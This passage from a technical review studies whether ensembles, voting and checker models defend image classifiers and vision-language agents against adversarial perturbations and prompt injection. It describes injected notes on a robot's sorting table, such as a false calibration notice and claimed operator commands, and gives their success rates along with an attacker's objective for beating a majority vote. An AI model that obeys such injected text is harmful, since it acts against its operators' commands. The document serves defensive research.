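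The full method also makes each member less sensitive to small changes in the training images, much as adversarial training does, so its success is not good evidence that diversity alone helps. In a further experiment in *TRS*, both penalties contributed, with smoothness contributing slightly more.

Against transfer attacks that changed each pixel by up to about 15 brightness steps, the full method classified more than 25% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while every other diverse ensemble tested classified less than 6% correctly.

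### Separating boundaries layer by layer

PARL sets out explicitly to diversify decision boundaries. Alam and colleagues argue that a network's final gradient depends on all its intermediate layers, so they try to make those layers respond differently as well. For members $i$ and $j$, PARL penalises

$$\sum_k \cos\big(\nabla_x F_i^{\,k}(x),\, \nabla_x F_j^{\,k}(x)\big),$$

where $F_i^{\,k}(x)$ is the sum of the outputs of layer $k$ in member $i$. Training averages this penalty over all pictures and applies it to every pair of networks. In the main experiments, Alam and colleagues used three ResNet-20 networks that decide by majority vote, and applied the penalty to their first seven convolutional layers. Restricting it to fewer layers improved accuracy on clean pictures but weakened the protection against transfer attacks.

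A transfer attack by projected gradient descent, with changes of up to about 18 brightness steps, left an ordinary ensemble correct on 1.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Accuracy was 3.1% for ADP, 7.6% for gradient alignment, 9.7% for DVERGE and 15.7% for PARL. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, PARL raised accuracy under the same attack from 5.4% to 21.5%. PARL lowered accuracy on clean pictures by two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about three on CIFAR-100.

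These attacks used a single surrogate ensemble. In Yang and colleagues' test with 30 versions of each picture, DVERGE with three networks was correct on 1.5% of pictures at the same limit. PARL's figure might fall similarly if the attacker had more attempts. Against white-box attacks, PARL was only marginally better than the other methods on CIFAR-10, and Alam and colleagues call its robustness there "still quite low".

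It is also uncertain how far PARL separates the decision boundaries. Alam and colleagues measured diversity by comparing networks' internal representations. They found less similarity, mostly in the early layers that the penalty targeted. But networks can represent a picture differently and still change their answers at nearly the same point, so a direct test would compare which perturbed pictures each network gets wrong.

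### Different members or stronger ones

Bui and colleagues made such a comparison for ensembles of two, counting how many attacked pictures fooled both members, one member or neither. They also proposed a training method, Crossing Collaborative Ensemble, in which each network trains on attacks against itself and on attacks against the others. If a network correctly classifies a picture altered to fool another member, training reinforces that answer. Otherwise, training makes the network uncertain, so its mistake is less likely to outweigh a correct answer from the other member when the ensemble averages its outputs.

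They compared this method with a version of ADP that included adversarial training, using white-box attacks with changes of up to eight brightness steps. When attacked individually, the ADP networks were correct on 31% and 33% of pictures and the collaborative ones on about 42% each. Attacks transferred more easily between the collaborative networks, so their weaknesses were more similar, but their ensemble was still slightly more robust, probably because its members were stronger. It was correct on 45.5% of pictures, compared with 42.9% for the ADP ensemble.

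Bui and colleagues conclude that an ensemble cannot be secure against white-box attacks unless its members are robust on their own. This may be too strong as a general rule, because enough perpendicular linear models can force an attacker to take an arbitrarily long step. But for ensembles of three or eight networks, the linear calculation allows only a modest gain, which is consistent with the experiments.

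They also tested ensembles of three networks with Auto-Attack, a standard set of four attacks. A single adversarially trained ResNet was correct on 16.1% of pictures, and three trained together without a diversity term on 18.4%. ADP reached 17.6% and the collaborative method 20.8%. With a simpler type of network, the corresponding figures were 25.1%, 25.5%, 28.1% and 31.9%. Adding a diversity method to adversarially trained ensembles therefore changed white-box accuracy by between about −1 and 6 percentage points. Under projected gradient descent alone, all four ResNet defences were correct on more than 40% of pictures, so testing with only that attack would have made each look more than twice as robust.

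## Ensembles of vision-language models and agents

An agent built on VLMs can combine models in more ways than a vote among image classifiers. The developer of the sorting robot could give one VLM two vision encoders that pass their embeddings to the same language model. The developer could also run three complete VLMs on the photograph and follow the plan that most of them choose, or have one VLM write the plan and another approve or reject it. People call all of these designs ensembles, but they fail in different ways.

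### Several encoders inside one model

Developers already combine encoders because a second one can help a model perceive fine detail. In June 2026 Malik and colleagues tested whether this could also make LLaVA secure, with a hardened encoder to resist perturbations and ordinary CLIP to supply the detail. They connected pairs of encoders to the language model, trained the model to use both, and computed perturbations with full access to the weights.

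| Vision encoders | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 | 75.7% | 34.8% |
| FARE | 117.9 | 61.1 | 66.7% | 42.5% |
| AdvXL-H | 108.4 | 93.8 | 66.4% | 51.0% |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 93.2 | 68.0% | 52.1% |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 | 76.3% | 32.6% |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 64.8 | 67.9% | 42.8% |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 94.4 | 68.6% | 52.1% |

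*CIDEr caption scores and question-answering accuracy in the experiments of Malik and colleagues, with changes of up to four brightness steps. FARE, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G are adversarially trained encoders.*

Each combination was about as robust as its weaker encoder. With both AdvXL-G and CLIP, the model did as well on clean images as with CLIP alone, but it was almost as vulnerable to attack. Combining two encoders of similar strength did no harm, but the second added almost nothing.

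Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G is most attractive for agents that have to read. On questions about text in clean pictures, the model was right 24% of the time with AdvXL-G alone, 44% with CLIP alone and 46% with both. Under attack, accuracy with both fell to 9%, the same as with CLIP alone.

A simple calculation shows why joining encoders differs from voting. Suppose that the language model chooses the blue basket if the sum of two contributions is positive, and that each encoder contributes 1 on the clean photograph. An attacker can lower the hardened encoder's contribution by at most 0.2 but the fragile encoder's by 5. The sum becomes

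$$(1-0.2) + (1-5) = -3.2,$$

and the robot chooses the red basket. Now suppose that three separate models vote, two with hardened encoders and one with a fragile encoder. The attacker can still push the fragile model's score down to −4, but that changes only one vote. The other two models keep scores of 0.8 and choose blue.

Averaging the models' probabilities gives less protection than counting votes. If the fooled model gives the red basket a probability of 99% and the other two give blue 60% each, the average probability of red is about 60%.

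A language model could learn to disregard an encoder when its embeddings look wrong. Ordinary training does little to teach this, because CLIP's embeddings are reliable on clean images and contain more detail than the hardened encoder's.

### Hardened encoders with the same weaknesses

Voting protects an agent only if one picture cannot fool most of the members. Some of Malik and colleagues' transfer tests are encouraging. Perturbations of up to eight brightness steps, computed on the AdvXL-H model, cut that model's caption score from 108 to 44. The same pictures cut AdvXL-G's score only from 110 to 95 and FARE's from 118 to 97, even though all these systems used the same language model. Perturbations computed with FARE did much more damage to the model with ordinary CLIP, cutting its score from 126 to 45, perhaps because FARE is a retrained version of CLIP.

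*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) found more overlap. The researchers kept LLaVA's language model and projection fixed and changed only the encoder. They used 500 questions that every version answered correctly on clean images, allowed changes of up to four brightness steps, and counted an attack as successful if it made the answer wrong.

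| Perturbation computed on | Tested on CLIP | Tested on FARE | Tested on TeCoA | Tested on Sim-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% |

*Attack success rates in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. All the encoders except CLIP are hardened.*

An attacker who had only FARE could fool the Sim-CLIP model in 11.6% of cases, almost as often as by attacking it directly (12.8%). Attacks built on Sim-CLIP fooled the FARE model in 11.8% of cases, compared with 13.8% for direct attacks. Both methods retrain CLIP while keeping its embeddings close to the originals, which may explain why attacks transfer so well between them. Attacks transferred between TeCoA and the other two hardened encoders kept about half their strength.

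Attack success rates are low for all the hardened encoders, so hardening helped. But a vote between FARE and Sim-CLIP might stop few of the remaining attacks, because the same pictures may have fooled both models. The overall rates don't measure how often that happened.

Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by mapping which pixels each model is sensitive to, and in which direction. The hardened encoders' maps resembled one another but had almost nothing in common with ordinary CLIP's. Hardening seems to make models ignore many irrelevant pixels and rely on the same meaningful parts of a picture.

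Models with different architectures may still be fooled by the same perturbation. In a test on image classifiers, perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a hardened ResNet-50 in only 0.4% of cases, while those computed on a hardened Swin-B fooled a hardened ViT-B, which has a different architecture, in 13.6%. In this test, how the models were trained affected transfer more than whether they shared an architecture.

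The overlap was much more serious for purifiers, programs such as DiffPure that clean a picture before a classifier receives it. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations through one lightweight purifier and tried them on eight others. The attacks succeeded in 58% to 96% of cases, and about 80% on average. On DiffPure the rate was 64%, compared with 6% for an ordinary attack that ignored purification. Every system used the same unhardened classifier, which helps the attacker but cannot fully explain the result, because only 7% of attacks got past DiffPure when they were computed through a simple averaging filter and the same classifier. Switching at random between purifiers may therefore add little protection.

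### One text for several models

A vote among models could fail against a written injection simply because all the models interpret the attacker's message correctly. The attack does not depend on a shared flaw in how they represent pixels.

In Chen and colleagues' transfer test, texts optimised on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen and colleagues also report figures of 43% and 46%, which are these transfer rates divided by the success rates of direct attacks on each target (47% for GPT-5.5 and 85% for Gemini). An attacker who never queried the target therefore kept a little under half of a direct attack's success. The paper incorrectly describes the 43% and 46% as the share of injections that beat Claude and then beat the other model too.

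These rates allow a rough estimate of how often the attack would succeed if all three models voted on each tool call. The texts succeeded on Claude in 47% of cases. If success on each model were independent, at least two models would make the attacker's call in about 28% of cases. If every text that worked on Gemini also worked on Claude, the figure would be at least 39%. The vote would help, but this attacker optimised against only one of the three models.

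An attacker who knew about the vote could include it in the search. CHAI, the method that searches for effective signs, counts the pictures on which a sign works. With three models $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$, the attacker would instead maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{3}\mathbf{1}\big[F_k(P,\; I_i \oplus S) = y_i^*\big] \ge 2\Big],$$

the number of pictures on which sign $S$ makes at least two models give the wanted output. Each draft would take three times as many queries.

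An attacker might not need a single text that works on both models. They could put two notes on the table, one worded for GPT-4o and the other for Gemini, both naming the same basket. The notes can lie side by side, whereas two perturbations have to share the same pixels. But the notes might interfere with each other, since Chang and colleagues found that adding a warning to an effective injection made it much weaker.

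### A vote on the sorting table

Samarakoon and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B separately and did not combine their answers by vote. Their results still let us calculate how a vote might have turned out.

The average success rates of the notes were $a = 0.270$, $b = 0.294$ and $c = 0.050$. If the models failed independently, the attacker would fool at least two of them with probability

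$$ab + ac + bc - 2abc \approx 0.10.$$

A rate of 10% is much better than GPT-4o's or Gemini's but twice Qwen's, so a majority vote can do worse than the ensemble's best member even when the models fail independently.

The calculation also leaves out the attacker's choice of note. The same kinds of notes worked on both GPT-4o and Gemini, so an attacker would choose one of those kinds.

| Note | GPT-4o | Gemini | Qwen | At least two models fooled |
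|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% | 10% if independent |
| False calibration notice about the blue basket | 89% | 82% | 3% | 71–85% |
| False system update that named the red basket | 86% | 68% | 2% | 54–70% |
| Request for a different item, with a command that named the blue basket | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

*Success rates from Samarakoon and colleagues. The last column is calculated, and its ranges cover every possible overlap between the models' failures.*

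GPT-4o obeyed the calibration notice in 89% of trials and Gemini in 82%, so both must have obeyed it in at least 71% (89 + 82 − 100). This lower limit holds however different the two models are internally. The vote would stop the note in the last row, which only Gemini obeyed.

An attack can fool most of the models in an ensemble without winning the majority vote, because the fooled models may choose different answers. The calibration notice ruled out the blue basket without naming another, so GPT-4o might have chosen red and Gemini green. With Qwen on blue, no basket would have a majority. A different note, which claimed to come from the operator, named one basket, so the models it fooled would all choose the same one. It succeeded in 80% of trials on average across the three models, so it fooled an average of 2.4 models per trial. If at least two models fail in a share $q$ of trials, the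 average number fooled can be at most $3q + (1-q)$. This must be at least 2.4, so $q$ is at least 70%.

The developer could make the robot move only when all three models agree. With the calibration notice present, the fruit would then go to the wrong basket in at most 3% of trials, because Qwen almost never followed the notice. But GPT-4o and Qwen would disagree in at least 86% of trials, and the robot would stop each time, so anyone could still halt the work by showing it the notice on a piece of paper.

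### Why the product of two failure rates is too low

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a general formula for such joint failures in an analysis of AI systems that write and test software. Let $b(x)$ and $t(x)$ be the probabilities that two components fail in situation $x$, and suppose that nothing else links their failures. Averaged over all situations,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t).$$

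The probability that two components both fail equals the product of their average failure rates only if the covariance between their failures is zero. If some situations are difficult for both components, the covariance is positive and they fail together more often than that product.

On the sorting table, multiplying the average failure rates for GPT-4o and Gemini gives a joint failure rate of 8%. Multiplying the rates within each of the four groups of notes and then averaging gives 15%. The seven-point difference is covariance, because both models were fooled more often by notes that claimed authority than by plain labels. For all three models, the same change raises the estimated share of trials in which a majority is fooled from 10% to about 17%. That estimate still doesn't account for differences between the notes within a group.

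The formula comes from research on N-version programming, in which independent teams write programs for the same specification and the programs vote on each result. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 with 27 programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that simultaneous failures were significantly more common than they would have been if the programs had failed independently, and that a few kinds of fault caused most of them. It also cites later work by Les Hatton, who argued that voting can still make software more reliable when failures are correlated. The comparison with model ensembles is only an analogy, because a program's inputs usually come from ordinary use, while an attacker looks for the inputs on which the covariance is highest.

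### Shared mistakes without an attacker

Language models also make many of the same ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public collections of test results. When two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because one is a vision-language model based on a close relative of the other. Even models from different companies may not be distinct. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between them.

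The study also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A developer who picks the best model from each company may therefore get a less diverse ensemble than one who picks weaker models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how shared errors affect a majority vote. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

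A model's confidence does not reliably reveal these errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and several Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to difficult science questions, and each tended to repeat its answer when asked again. The sample was small, with only 12 shared errors in one comparison, so chance could explain part of the overlap.

To compare pairs of models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes the measure

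$$\mathrm{CWA} = \frac{\text{pairs of answers that are both wrong and identical}}{\text{pairs in which at least one answer is wrong}}.$$

Researchers could use the same measure for attacks, counting the attacker's chosen action as the wrong answer. If GPT-4o and Gemini failed independently at their average rates on the sorting table, the measure would be 16%. For the false calibration notice, it would be between 71% and 92%, provided both models chose the same basket.

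The mistakes models make without an attack are indirect evidence of how they respond to one. Two models may share a misconception about the law and still react differently to a note on a table, as Gemini and Qwen did. But the results are a reason to measure how often an ensemble's members fail together before relying on their differences.

### A second model as a checker

When one model checks another's plans, an attack succeeds only if the planner writes a bad plan and the checker misses it. Ghanem's formula also applies here, with $b$ as the planner's failure rate and $t$ as the rate at which the checker misses bad plans. When GPT-4o checked its own plans on the sorting table, it missed about 15% of the bad ones, assuming that the check created no new errors. A different model might miss fewer, but this cannot be predicted from how often models obey notes, because judging a plan is a different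 task from writing one.

Ghanem proposes a ratio that would help to measure it:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{share of the planner's own bad plans that the checker misses}}{\text{share of bad plans from other sources that the checker misses}}.$$

If $\rho$ is 1, the checker catches the planner's errors as well as it catches errors from other sources. If $\rho$ is above 1, the two models tend to fail on the same inputs.

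Ghanem notes that a human reviewer who reads a machine's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer independent of the machine. The same may be true of a checking model that receives the plan and its justification, particularly if the justification repeats the attacker's claim. A developer could have the checker first choose a basket from the operator's command and then compare its choice with the plan, but the checker can still read the note if it also receives the photograph.

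*AgentVisor* (2026) describes a checking layer for text-based agents. Instructions injected into retrieved material succeeded in less than 4% of cases with every checking model tested. The choice of checking model had more effect on the agent's usefulness, which under attack was 77% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 64% with GLM-4.7. As with other defences, the low attack success rate is convincing only if it holds against adaptive attacks.

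Results for text may also not apply to agents that receive pictures. Chen and colleagues simulated an OpenClaw agent that received messages from strangers. Optimised text messages alone produced the attacker's tool call in 0% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 32% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A basic text message with an optimised picture produced it in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. A checker that inspected only the text messages would have missed the picture that raised these rates.

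Ghanem argues that checks that do not use a language model, such as fixed programs and formal proofs, can restore independence for the kinds of error they cover. One example is the rule that the sorting robot's choice of basket must come from the operator's command.

### Cost, delay and lost function

A vote among three VLMs needs three model calls for each decision. Running them in parallel reduces the delay but requires more computing power, which a drone or a small robot may not have. If each model is slow on 5% of requests, independently of the others, a robot that waits for all three will be slow on about 14% of decisions. It could save time by acting as soon as two agree. A checker has to wait for the plan, so its delay always adds to the planner's.

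Requiring agreement also causes false stops. If each of three models makes a mistake on 5% of ordinary tasks and the mistakes are independent, at least one model will be wrong on about 14% of tasks. Correlated mistakes would make disagreements rarer, but would also make the vote a weaker safeguard.

Many agents produce outputs that are hard to count as votes, because two sound plans can use different words and a web agent may be able to reach the same page through a menu or a search box. Repeat-After-Me, by contrast, makes every fooled model produce the same tool call. In a vote of five models, two identical malicious calls could beat three sensible actions that all differ. A safer rule would require a majority of all members for any action with serious consequences.

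VLAs raise a different problem because they output movements. If one model steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average goes straight into it. Averaging also lets a single compromised model shift the arm's movement by a large amount. Taking the median of each coordinate would limit that shift, but might produce a movement that no model proposed.

Voting can also make an agent ignore signs it should obey, so a vote that ignores more of an attacker's notes may also ignore more legitimate ones. If three models followed legitimate notices at the rates in Chang and colleagues' undefended tests (65% for GPT-4o, 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and chose independently, a majority would follow only about 34% of them.

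There is very little direct evidence on mixed-model defences. A limited search found no experiment in which different VLMs vote on an agent's action while someone injects instructions, and no adaptive test of such a vote on an embodied agent. The search did not cover debate between models thoroughly, so relevant tests may exist. A useful test would let the attacker query every model in the ensemble and optimise against the final decision. It would report how often the attack succeeds, how often the robot stops and how many genuine signs it obeys.
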